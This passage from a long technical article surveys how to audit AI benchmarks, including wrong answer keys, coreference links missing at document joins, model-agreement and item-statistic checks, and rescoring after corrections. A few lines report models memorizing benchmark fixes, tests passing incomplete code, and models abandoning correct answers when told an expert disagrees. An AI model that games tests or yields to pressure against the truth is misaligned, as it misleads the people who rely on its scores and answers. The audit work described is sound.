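| Spider 2.0-Snow | Jin and Zhu | 121 questions with a public key | Wrong key or ambiguous question | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | Zhai and colleagues | All questions | Change to the question or answer | About 26%, plus unresolved questions |

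OpenAI used the strictest definition, counting a fault in SWE-bench Verified only if it made a task nearly impossible. Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions, which a system can still get right if it happens to choose the annotators' reading. Their definition would probably have produced a share higher than 16% for SWE-bench Verified.

The 59% for SWE-bench Verified applies only to tasks that o3 often failed and is weak evidence about the other 362. Starting from failures is an efficient way to find correct answers that the scorer rejects, but it misses wrong answers that the scorer accepts. The 16% is therefore a minimum for the whole benchmark.

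Most of the auditors also had an interest in the result. OpenAI sells models, and a failed task reflects less badly on the company if the task was broken. Both of its audits came when the best score was around 80%, so nobody had looked as closely while the benchmarks were still being used to compare earlier models. But some of OpenAI's findings count against its own results, including evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorized fixes and that some tests let incomplete code pass.

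OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details. Most of the problems are private, so outsiders can't check Epoch AI's corrections.

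Zhai and colleagues work for the company that makes the Qwen models, one of which is in their comparison. That model gained 8.2 points on the full exam, less than four of the other six models did, so the repairs did not favour it. They also published the repaired questions, so anyone can check them. FutureHouse sells no competing exam, but its audit relied on its own literature agent, and finding a high error rate in the exam is good publicity for the agent.

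Jin and Zhu have no model on the BIRD leaderboard, but they recommend their own checking agent to other benchmark makers, and they made the final decisions about faults themselves. Still, theirs is the only one of these audits that drew a random sample, corrected the answer key and rescored every system. The ranking also changed most in their audit.

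## Finding artefacts and testing whether they are real

An auditor can check single-answer questions one by one, but a joined text has far too many pairs of mentions to check individually, so the search for missing links has to start at the joins.

### Locating the joins

The script that built the benchmark usually records which source documents went into each text. If the script is lost, an auditor can search the joined text for the first sentence of each source document. If the sources are lost too, unusually short chains may suggest where to look.

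*Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a paper on cutting documents into pieces for search systems, counts the pronouns that a cut separates from the name they refer to. It defines a boundary b as separating two mentions if s < b ≤ t, where s is the start of the first mention and t is the end of the second. The same formula works for joins.

The auditor first applies the test to the key. If the documents share names but no chain in the key crosses a join, the annotators probably never compared the documents. The auditor then applies the test to a model's output and lists the links that cross a join but are missing from the key. Merging two chains produces many crossing pairs, so it is better to list only one link per merger, between the last mention before the join and the first one after it.

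### Precision on either side of a join

Models make more mistakes when linking distant mentions, so low precision across a join is not enough to show a gap in the key. The auditor can group the links by the number of words between the two mentions and plot precision for each group, with separate curves for links inside a document and links across a join. If precision at 500 words is 0.75 inside documents and close to zero across joins, distance does not explain the difference.

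Links may still be harder to find across documents, because another writer uses other names and assumes other knowledge. *Cross-document Coreference Resolution over Predicted Mentions* (2021) tested a model on ECB+, whose key contains links between articles, and the model scored higher within documents than across them in every setting. It is therefore useful to compare a model's precision on the joined texts with its precision on a corpus like ECB+. If about half of its links between documents are marked correct on that corpus and almost none are on the joined texts, the joined texts' key is the likelier cause.

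### The joined text and its parts

The next step is to measure how many points the crossing links take off the score. One way is to score each piece separately and average the results, as in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*. On a joined text, this removes the crossing links but also gives the model less context.

The auditor can separate the two effects with three scores. The auditor first scores the model's output on the whole text, then cuts the model's chains at the joins between documents and scores the output again. For the third score, the model reads each document alone, and the auditor pools the counts of links, mentions and chains across documents to compute one score. If the scores are 71, 78 and 77, the crossing links lowered the score by 7 points, and reading the other documents raised the score for links inside each document by 1 point.

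If no chain in the key crosses a join, the second score equals the score the same output would get if the scorer handled each part separately and pooled the counts. Pooling matters because averaging over documents gives a short document as much weight as a long one. Even a loss of 7 points does not show whether the model or the key is wrong, so someone has to read the links.

### Adjudicating a sample

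Suppose a model made 400 links that cross a join and count as errors, one per merger. The auditor draws 100 of them at random, and people who do not know where the links came from judge 80 correct. The auditor therefore estimates that 80% of the 400 "errors" belong in the key. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. Because the sample is a quarter of all the links, the margin is slightly smaller, about 7 points. Between 290 and 350 of the 400 links are probably correct.

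If the model returned 2,000 links in total and 1,400 were in the key, its measured precision was 0.70. Counting the estimated 320 correct links missing from the key raises it to 0.86.

The reviewers should also judge pairs whose answer the auditor already knows, such as true links from inside a document and pairs of different people with the same surname. If they see only the model's crossing links, they may start accepting links by habit. Suppose they accept 95% of the known true links but also 40% of the known false ones. If p is the real share of correct links, they will accept 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) of the sample. Setting this equal to the estimate of 0.80 gives a p of 0.73, so the reviewers' leniency would have added 7 points.

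Reviewers also need to be able to answer that a passage is inconclusive. In Hlava Cor, a corpus on how people differ in judging coreference (*Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, 2026), annotators saw a highlighted expression with its nearby and more distant context and identified what it referred to. They got no list of candidates, could answer "no antecedent" or enter a question mark, and noted how much context they had needed. For links across joins, the auditor could report undecided cases separately. If 6 of the 20 links that reviewers did not accept were undecided, the share of correct links would be between 80% and 86% before sampling error.

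### Models that agree against the key

For single-answer questions, the easiest way to find possible errors in the key is to look for questions where several models agree on a different answer. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in December 2026 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key.

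The key was wrong on 63 of the 69 questions, and the other six remained unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. In a typical case, the question asked what happens to US net exports and output when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer was that both fall. All 12 models answered that only net exports fall, which is correct because an import does not reduce domestic output.

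The false-alarm rate was therefore at most 6 in 69, or 9%, but the method misses many wrong keys. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the old key on only 34 of them, or 40%. If the method also found 40% of all wrong keys, the 5,406 questions would contain about 158, or 2.9%. The real number is probably higher, because experts tend to find the more obvious errors, which are also easier for models to find.

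Requiring all 12 models to agree also limits the search to errors that cannot change their ranking. Every model lost the same 61 points, so correcting the key raises every score by 1.1 percentage points.

### When the models are wrong together

Agreement among models on an answer that differs from the key is weaker evidence of a wrong key on harder tests, where models share wrong answers more often. Suppose 2% of 1,000 keys are wrong and all the models find the right answer to 60% of those questions, so their agreement correctly flags 12 keys. If they also share a wrong answer on 0.1% of the 980 sound questions, about one sound key is flagged too, and 92% of the flags are right. If they share a wrong answer on 5% of the sound questions, 49 sound keys are flagged, and only 20% of the flags are right.

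*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question. When all eight agreed, their answer was marked wrong in 13% to 22% of cases on three medical benchmarks and in 79% on a much harder one, MedXpertQA. These figures assume the answer key is correct, so some of the answers marked wrong may be right, but errors in the key are unlikely to account for most of the 79%.

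The paper also asked the models again after showing them retrieved evidence against their answer. The models changed between 14% and 27% of the wrong answers they had agreed on, compared with 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Their agreement is therefore a weak reason to suspect the key if they change their answer when shown such evidence. It is not much stronger if they keep the answer, because they also kept most of their wrong answers.

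Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on four medical benchmarks and used another language model to audit the answer keys. On 107 questions, no model's answer matched the key. At least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of these, and the auditor found a fault in 59 of the 94. The auditor's own answer matched the models' shared answer on 45.

Of the 65 questions with a confirmed fault among the 107, 18 had a wrong key and one had an outdated key. The other 46 were ambiguous or had another acceptable answer. The auditor did not see the models' answers or know which questions they had failed. Nananukul and Kejriwal had mixed in 60 questions that all the models solved, and the auditor flagged none of them. That is good evidence that it did not flag questions indiscriminately, but the auditor was itself a model, and clinicians have yet to review its judgements.

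Models can also agree because they share a procedure. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) studied four systems that searched companies' annual reports for thresholds in loan agreements. Other language models read a sample of the reports in full. The sample contained 140 reports where all four systems had found a threshold, and 138 of them had one. It also contained 220 where all four had found none, and 16 of those had one. The systems missed these thresholds because of rules they shared, such as which passages to read and which quotations to accept.

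Coreference models trained on the same joined texts have the same problem. If they all learned not to link across a join, their agreement with the key can't show whether the links are missing. The design used for the annual reports avoids this problem because it samples cases where everyone agrees and has outsiders read the original text. For coreference, those outsiders should be people, or models that were never trained on the key.

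People should also check the questions that agreement flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, took every multiple-choice question that at most one model solved and checked it against the original exam materials. Two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had a wrong key. The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to an earlier question that the models did not see.

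### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm called confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten test sets. It needs a classifier that gives a probability for every class and was not trained on the labels being checked. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives to that class on the items labelled with it.

Suppose the classifier gives "husky" an average probability of 0.70 on images labelled "husky". An image labelled "wolf" becomes a suspect if its probability of "husky" is 0.75, but not if it is 0.65. Each class has its own threshold because the classifier is generally more confident about some classes than others. Counting the suspects for each pair of classes gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse the two.

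Crowd workers confirmed about half of the labels that the algorithm flagged across the ten test sets. The algorithm also misses many problems, since experts later found them in 16% of a sample of ImageNet images it had not flagged. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested a different automatic signal, based on how models' probabilities for the answer options change when a program alters the question. Its flags caught only two to four of nine MMLU questions that expert review had found to be flawed, and the paper recommends them just for deciding what people should check first.

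Confident learning works best when annotators make scattered mistakes that most of the training data contradict. Links missing across joins are a consistent error, so a classifier trained on the joined texts learns that mentions in different documents are unrelated. It gives the true links a low probability, and confident learning flags none of them. Training the classifier on a corpus that includes these links would avoid the problem.

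### Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

Exam designers check each question by subtracting the share of weak candidates marked correct from the share of strong candidates marked correct, and the same statistic works for models. If one of the six strongest models and five of the six weakest are marked correct on a question, the difference is 1/6 − 5/6, or −0.67. The difference should normally be positive for a sound question, so a negative one suggests that the answer key marks a wrong answer as correct.

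Chance produces such values too. If each of the 12 models had an even chance of answering a question correctly, the weaker half would have at least four more correct models than the stronger half about 1.9% of the time. A test with 1,000 such questions would give about 19 false alarms. Using more models makes the statistic more reliable if they are not close variants of each other.

Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* presents a method of this kind as an alternative to checking all of MMLU's 14,000 questions by hand. It flags questions whose statistics fall outside the range expected if a single score sums up a model's ability. Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions, depending on the benchmark. These include ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and scoring errors, such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4".

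Stanford AI Lab counts 88 flawed questions, or about 5%, in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. Strong models solve nearly all the sound questions, so the flawed ones can determine how they rank.

This method complements the search for unanimous disagreement, which misses questions that weak models pass. The statistic relies on a difference between strong and weak models, so it cannot flag a question that every model fails.

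The statistic's weak point is that the auditor must first decide which models are strong. Ranking them by total score on the suspect test is roughly right if most of its questions are sound. But if the text has many joins and the answer key has no links across them, models that stop at the joins may score highest. The statistic would then treat the correct models as weak and flag the few questions that only they get right. Ranking the models on a different benchmark avoids this circularity.

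### Language models that choose what people review

The methods above use a model's answer as indirect evidence about the key. A language model can also judge the key's answer directly and pass doubtful items to people. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties.

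To get a reliable key, two reviewers with mathematical training first checked the 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and 100 from MALLS, whose formulas GPT-4 had written. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9% of cases for FOLIO and 7% for MALLS, and settled the disagreements by discussion.

They judged 117 formulas wrong in FOLIO (42.5%) and 42 in MALLS. One MALLS sentence reads, "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The answer key reversed the implication, so that every relaxing vacation included both, and a model that translated the sentence correctly got no credit. The FOLIO rate is high partly because 73 of its items are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story wrong.

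Three models then translated the sentences again for scoring against the corrected formulas.

| Model | FOLIO, old key | FOLIO, new key | MALLS, old key | MALLS, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |

On FOLIO, the models ranked in the same order after the corrections, but Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 to 12.7 points. The faulty answer key may not explain the whole increase, because the corrections also changed the list of symbols that the models had to use.

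In the review method, a model received each sentence with its old formula and answered "yes", "no" or "?". If it answered "no" or "?", it also wrote a corrected formula. Reviewers would check the "?" items first, then the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. With Gemma as the judge, the FOLIO key reached 90% accuracy after reviewers checked 20% of its items, and the MALLS key after 5%. In random order, reviewers would have had to check 76% of the items in either dataset.

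These figures come from a simulated reviewer who never makes a mistake, and they include corrections that no person would have checked. In MALLS, 58% of the formulas were correct at the start, so fixing 5 items out of 100 could raise accuracy only to 63%. The rest of the rise came from formulas that Gemma rewrote. These rewrites matched the human corrections, but if a benchmark adopted such rewrites unchecked, its answer key could favour Gemma's way of translating ambiguous sentences.

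Gemma marked only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas as wrong. It answered "yes" on around half of the items, and more than 97% of those formulas were correct, so it missed no more than about four of FOLIO's 117 wrong formulas. GPT-4o-mini did worse. Even with its best prompts, reviewers would have had to check 46% of FOLIO to find 90% of the wrong formulas. Prompts that told Gemma to be sceptical made its ordering of the formulas worse. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the false-alarm rate on a small checked sample before using the method on new data.

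They also ran the method on 213 formulas from student exercises that an automatic tool had already verified. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points when the models' unnecessary corrections were applied without review. Every audit would benefit from such a control, because a method that reports errors in a correct answer key will overcount the errors in a faulty one.

The choice of judge also affects how well errors are found. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled images and texts, and a model estimated the chance that each label was wrong. A model other than GPT-4o was usually best at finding the errors, though GPT-4o was competitive at checking its own labels. For an existing benchmark, the judge should differ from the model that wrote the answer key, as when Gemma checked the GPT-4 formulas in MALLS.

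| Method | Material | Flags confirmed | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models agree against the key | 5,406 MMLU questions | 63 of 69 | 34 of 85 |
| At least eight of 12 models agree, and all miss the key | Four medical benchmarks | 59 of 94, by a language model | Not measured |
| Confident learning | Ten test sets | About half | Not measured |
| Item statistics | Several benchmarks | Up to 84% | Not measured |
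| Changes in answer probabilities | 373 MMLU questions | Not reported here | 2 to 4 of 9 |
| Gemma judges each formula | 275 FOLIO items | Roughly 8 in 10 | At least 113 of 117 |

The last row is an estimate from the size and accuracy of the "yes" group. Gemma found far more of the errors than the other methods did, but it left half of the dataset for people to check.

### Auditing only the failures

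Many audits, including OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, begin with the answers that the scorer rejected. Such an audit can only raise scores. Suppose a model gets credit for 800 of 1,000 questions, and an audit of the other 200 finds 50 where the model was right and the key was wrong. The corrected score is 850. If the model also gave the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of the 800, its true score is 830.

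Models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, models did at least as well on questions with wrong keys as on the rest in some subjects, including professional law and formal logic. Checking only the questions that models failed would have missed many of these errors. The paper avoided this by having people check randomly selected questions in each subject, regardless of the models' answers.

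Reviewers can do less work by checking every failure but only a random sample of the accepted answers. If they check 200 of the 800 accepted answers and find five that match a wrong key, the estimate for all 800 is 20, give or take about 15. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows whether the correction is too generous by a fraction of a point or by several points.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) examined the wrong answers of 18 models and attributed 73% of them to errors of visual perception. Such a breakdown gives no information about the answers marked correct.

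If reviewers comparing two models check only model A's failures, they will find the answer-key errors that counted against A but miss those that counted only against model B. The corrected ranking then favours A. Checking the same random items for every model, as Jin and Zhu did for database queries, removes this advantage.

In joined texts, the equivalent mistake is to check only the links that one model made. The estimate of 320 missing links in the earlier example leaves out every true link the model did not make, so it corrects precision but not recall. The auditor can pool the links of several models and add a random sample of likely pairs that none of them linked, such as mentions with the same surname in different documents.

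### Reviewers who see the model's answer

A fluent answer with a worked solution can persuade a reviewer that the answer key is wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, doctoral students reviewed 250 rejected answers to decide whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. They saw the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review. Two reviewers judged 196 of the answers and agreed on 140 (71%), and a third review settled the disagreements. Because both reviewers read the AI's review, the agreement rate does not show whether it influenced them.

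The clearest evidence of such drift concerns language models, which now do much of the auditing. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), models answered a question, were told that an expert disagreed, and could then revise their answer. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points for five models, and 70% of their reversals went from a correct answer to a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model whose accuracy did not fall. People may be more or less easily swayed than these models, but a language model auditing an answer key should not be told beforehand which answer came from an expert.

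The simplest protection is to hide the model's answer from reviewers. Brunello and colleagues' reviewers corrected the formulas without seeing the tested models' answers, and Nananukul and Kejriwal's auditor wrote its own answer first. When the subject is too difficult for this, reviewers can see the key's answer and the model's in random order without labels. For links across a join, reviewers can read the two passages and decide whether both concern the same person, without learning that a model linked them.

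An auditor can also measure the drift by showing the model's answer to only half of the reviewers. With 100 items in each group, acceptance rates of 80% and 70% would not establish an effect, because the margin of error on the difference is 12 points. With 400 items in each group, the margin falls to 6 points.

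## Correcting the key, the scoring or the text

Once an audit confirms that a key is missing correct links between joined documents, the benchmark's makers can add the links, split the text back into separate documents, or keep the joined text and have the scorer ignore links between documents. All three repairs stop the scorer from counting those links as errors, but only adding them to the key tests whether a model can find them.

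### Three repairs of the same key

In the example of two joined reports that each mention the same person four times, the model that links mentions across the join gets a CoNLL F1 of 0.678 on the faulty key, and the model that does not gets 1.

If annotators add the missing links, the key has one chain of eight mentions and the two scores swap. This repair takes the most work, since the LongtoNotes annotators needed 400 hours just to connect existing chains.

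If the makers split the text, the models read each report alone and both score 1. The benchmark then has no long texts, so it can't show that one of the models can follow a person from one report to the next.

Masking keeps the long text but excludes links across the join from the score. For LEA, which counts pairs of mentions, the scorer skips the 16 pairs that cross the join, and the linking model's precision rises from 12/28 to 12/12. MUC, B-cubed and CEAF-e compare whole chains, so the scorer first has to cut each of the model's chains at the join. Both models again score 1.

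| Repair | Model that links across the join | Model that stops at the join | What the benchmark gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 1 | A fair comparison |
| Add the links | 1 | 0.678 | Annotators' time |
| Split the text | 1 | 1 | Long texts and long-range links |
| Mask the links across the join | 1 | 1 | Credit for true long-range links and penalties for false ones |

The missing penalties matter when a model merges too much. If the two reports were about different women with the same surname, a model that merged them would still score 1 after the cut. The scorer would still penalise a model that merged two people within one report. For example, if the model linked both Clara Voss and her Austrian counterpart in Thursday's report to the minister in Monday's, Thursday's mentions of the two would still form a single chain after the cut.

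### Scoring the links between documents on their own

Upadhyay, Gupta and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Evaluation for Cross Document Event Coreference*, measured how much a system's score rises when the scorer overlooks its false links. They used a simple program that links two event mentions in ECB+ whenever their main words have the same dictionary form, so it links the firing of a basketball coach to a fire in a supermarket. When they scored all the test articles as one text, the program had a CoNLL F1 of 38.2. Scoring each topic separately raised this to 54.2, and scoring each subtopic separately, to 59.2. Leaving out singletons as well, as an earlier study had done, raised it to 67.0.

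The lowest of these scores is the most accurate only if the key has all the true links between topics. That is plausible for events, because each topic covers different ones, but the same person can appear in several topics. Cattan, Eirew and colleagues (2020) point out in *Streamlining Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* that Barack Obama appears in two ECB+ subtopics about different nominations for surgeon general. Scoring the subtopics separately ignores that true link along with the false ones.

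Upadhyay and colleagues also constructed a case in which a system that links event mentions only within documents gets exactly the same score as one that links them across documents too. They proposed reducing all mentions of an event in one document to a single mention before scoring, in both the key and the output, so that only links between documents affect the score.

In the two-report example, each report would contribute one mention. With the links added to the key, the linking model scores 1. The model that stops at the join returns two singletons and scores 0 on MUC, 0.667 on B-cubed and 0.444 on CEAF-e, for a CoNLL F1 of 0.370. Makers who have completed their key can report this score beside the masked one, so that readers can see whether a model is weak within documents or between them.

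Separating long chains from short ones is harder than splitting a text at a join, which has a fixed position where the scorer can cut both the key and the output. This is why the organisers of the 2026 contest gave up on a separate measure for long chains. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 words and a chain in the key spans 1,020. A model that finds every mention except the last might return a chain of 980 words. The scorer would discard that chain and treat the whole entity as missed, even though the model left out only one mention. Selecting chains by their length in the key alone would avoid this, but then the scorer would not penalise false long chains.

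Novák and colleagues compared whole documents instead. Ordering the documents by the longest gap between neighbouring mentions, rather than by the range of their chains, made little difference.

### Conventions that flatter models

Scoring conventions can also inflate models' scores. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* gives an example with ten mentions, five singletons and five in two chains. System S1 finds all ten mentions but merges both chains and one singleton into a single chain. System S2 keeps the two chains apart but adds an extra mention to one of them, misses two singletons and gets the boundaries of two others wrong.

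| What the scorer counts | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and singletons together (CoNLL F1) | 76.8 | 59.2 |
| Chains only (CoNLL F1) | 57.5 | 86.5 |
| Finding mentions (F1) | 100 | 66.7 |

S1 gets the higher combined score because it is better at finding mentions, although S2 is much better at coreference. The paper therefore recommends one score for finding mentions, including singletons, and another for linking them, excluding singletons. Linking a singleton to something else still lowers the linking score. Separate scores also make it easier to compare corpora with and without singletons, since a model no longer loses points for returning singletons that the key lacks.

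The same reversal occurs with trained models. In *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021) tested six models on trivia questions where annotators had marked only certain types of entity. A model trained on LitBank, which has a similar restriction, had the best overall score, 50.5, against 46.5 for one trained on PreCo. On chains of two or more mentions, the LitBank model had the worst score, 41.2, and the PreCo model had the best, 50.3.

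*Realistic Evaluation Principles* then removed three lenient conventions from event scoring on ECB+. Earlier studies had counted singletons, given models the key's mentions as input, and let models work on one subtopic at a time. With all three conventions in place, the paper's own model scored 81.0. Its score fell to 71.1 without singletons, to 54.4 when it also had to find the mentions itself, and to 48.6 when it also had to work on whole topics. The paper gives the total drop as 33 points.

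The drop combines two effects. Counting singletons inflates the score directly. A program that makes no links and returns every given mention as a singleton got 38.8. But finding mentions in raw text is extra work, so the 16.7 points lost in that step reflect a harder task more than the removal of an unfair advantage. Leaving out singletons also doesn't restore links missing from the key. If two documents each mention a person once and the key doesn't link the mentions, a model that links them still loses points.

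### Search scores that skip unjudged documents

Search researchers face the same choice over documents that nobody judged. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref, which uses only judged documents:

bpref = (1 / R) × Σ (1 − n / R)

R is the number of documents judged relevant to the query. The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system returned. For each of these, n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, capped at R.

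Suppose R is 4 and a system returns eight documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, relevant. The four relevant documents have 0, 1, 1 and 2 irrelevant documents above them, so bpref is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.75. Average precision, which for search is the mean of the precision at each relevant document, is 0.625 if the scorer treats the unjudged documents as irrelevant. Removing those two documents would raise average precision to 0.771 and leave bpref at 0.75.

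Buckley and Voorhees tested a slightly modified bpref by randomly deleting judgements from three TREC collections. Its ranking of the systems stayed close to the original, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9, until about half of the judgements had been deleted in the noisiest collection and about three quarters in TREC-8. Rankings by average precision changed after fewer deletions. But missing judgements in real collections aren't random, and they warn that a good system of a new kind might return more unjudged documents. They left open whether bpref scores such systems fairly.

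A simpler method is to delete the unjudged documents from a system's results and apply an ordinary measure to the condensed list that remains. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, checked this on TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers about the pandemic. After the contest, other researchers had run search models that match by meaning and had people judge the documents that only these models found. The scores are nDCG over the first ten results, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

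| System | Share of top ten unjudged | Unjudged counted as irrelevant | Condensed list | Bootstrapped estimate | All documents judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |
| Best system in the first round | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant ranks ANCE below the best system of the contest, although ANCE was better. Condensed lists correct that mistake but rank TAS-B, which was much worse than the best system, above it. Scoring with condensed lists treats unjudged documents as if they were as good as the judged ones, and many of TAS-B's unjudged documents were worse.

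For the bootstrapped estimate, a program randomly assigns each unjudged document a relevance grade, based on how often judged documents in the pool and in the system's own results were relevant. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the most likely score. The estimate correctly ranks each of the three models above or below the best contest system, though its score for TAS-B is still 0.078 too high. On three other collections, where Fröbe and colleagues removed one group's contributions at a time, the average τ with the true ranking was 0.832 for the bootstrapped estimate, 0.801 for counting unjudged documents as irrelevant and 0.773 for condensed lists.

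Masking the links across a join resembles using a condensed list, since it removes the unchecked links and judges the model on the rest. Benchmark makers who can't afford new annotation could at least publish two scores, one that counts every link across the join as wrong and one that counts every link as right. For the linking model in the two-document example, these are 0.678 and 1.

### Ignore regions and checked images

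Many image benchmarks have ignore regions like KITTI's, where the annotation is incomplete and the scorer doesn't penalise detections. Scorers normally match two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, but this doesn't work for ignore regions. If a detector finds a person of 10 by 20 pixels inside an ignore region of 100 by 100, the result is 200 / 10,000, or 0.02, which is too low to count as a match, so the detection would still be an error. *The 1st Tiny Object Detection Challenge* (2020) divides the shared area by the area of the detection instead, which gives 1 here.

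Ignore regions also depend on annotators marking them correctly. According to *TIDE* (2020), a paper on object detection errors, COCO's annotators often forgot to flag a box as a crowd. The scorer then treats the box as one large object, and a detector that finds the individual people in it loses points.

Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) designed *LVIS*, a benchmark with more than 1,000 categories, to allow for incomplete labels. Nobody could check 164,000 images for every category, and many objects belong to several categories. If annotators label a toy deer only as a toy, a detector that reports a deer is right but loses points under closed-world scoring.

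For each category, LVIS has one set of images in which annotators marked every instance and another in which they confirmed there are none. The scorer evaluates a category only on these images and ignores detections of it elsewhere. The images without instances are needed to catch detectors that report the category everywhere. The makers don't disclose which test images belong to which set, so a detector has to perform well on all of them.

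Annotators also recorded whether they had found every instance. In the 9% of cases where they had not, the scorer ignores extra detections but still penalises a detector for missing the marked objects. The LVIS images were chosen without machine learning, so a new kind of detector should not be at a disadvantage, whereas bpref's judged documents come from the results of earlier search systems.

The same design would suit joined texts. Ten documents form 45 pairs. Annotators could fully link 10 pairs chosen at random and record which of them have no person or thing in common. The scorer would count links between documents only for those 10 pairs. The benchmark would still test long-range linking and penalise false links, with less than a quarter of the work of comparing every pair.

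### Removing items or repairing them

A simpler option for single-answer benchmarks is to drop the faulty questions, but this makes the test easier if the faults are concentrated among hard questions. Suppose a test has 60 easy and 40 hard questions, and 4 of the easy and 16 of the hard ones are faulty. A model solves 90% of sound easy questions and 50% of sound hard ones. After removal, it scores 62.4 out of 80, or 78%. If the makers had repaired all 20 questions and the model solved them at the same rates, it would have scored 74%.

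Weighting the groups 60 to 40, as in the original test, also gives 74%. Reweighting doesn't help if the faulty questions were the hardest in their group, so repairing them is better where possible. Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty FrontierMath problems.

Only some repairs require models to answer again. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules to cases, a corrected reference answer or scorer can be applied to stored responses as long as the question and the rules stay the same. Restoring a missing rule changes the input, so the models have to be rerun. To fix an ambiguous baggage question in an airline test, the auditors would have had to add that the cheapest allocation is preferred, which would have created a different task.

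Adding links to a coreference key changes only the reference answers, so anyone who kept the old outputs can rescore them. If the benchmark's makers split the text, the models have to be run again on the new version.

### Comparing scores across versions

Every correction makes new scores incomparable with older ones, and the difference can be large. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) ran GPT-4, a leading model of 2024, on the old and corrected versions of a test of office work. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, although only about 14% of the tasks had corrections that changed which answers could pass. The paper warns against comparing scores from 2026 with scores from 2024.

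Running an old model on both versions of a benchmark shows how much the corrections change that model's score. Adding the same number of points to every old score would be wrong, because corrections help some models more than others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared the scores of 19 agents on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work on a computer's command line. Scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, so the overall order changed little, but comparisons between agents with similar scores depended on the version.

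Corrections can also lower scores. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a faulty scorer read the state left by the reference solution, and so passed agents that had failed. Correcting it reduced the pass rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. The reduction was uneven enough to change the comparison between the four agents.

If a correction makes new scores incomparable with old ones, that is a reason to keep the old version available and store every model's outputs. It doesn't justify keeping the faults, because old scores that depend on a faulty key were never as comparable as they seemed.

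Rescoring can introduce errors of its own. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that has a command for regrading old runs with new code. One release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its changelog did not warn that scores were no longer comparable. Regrading 800 old runs with the new criteria flipped 77 results, in both directions, and two models swapped places. In another case, the command still printed a number even though four scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

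### Version numbers and audit trails

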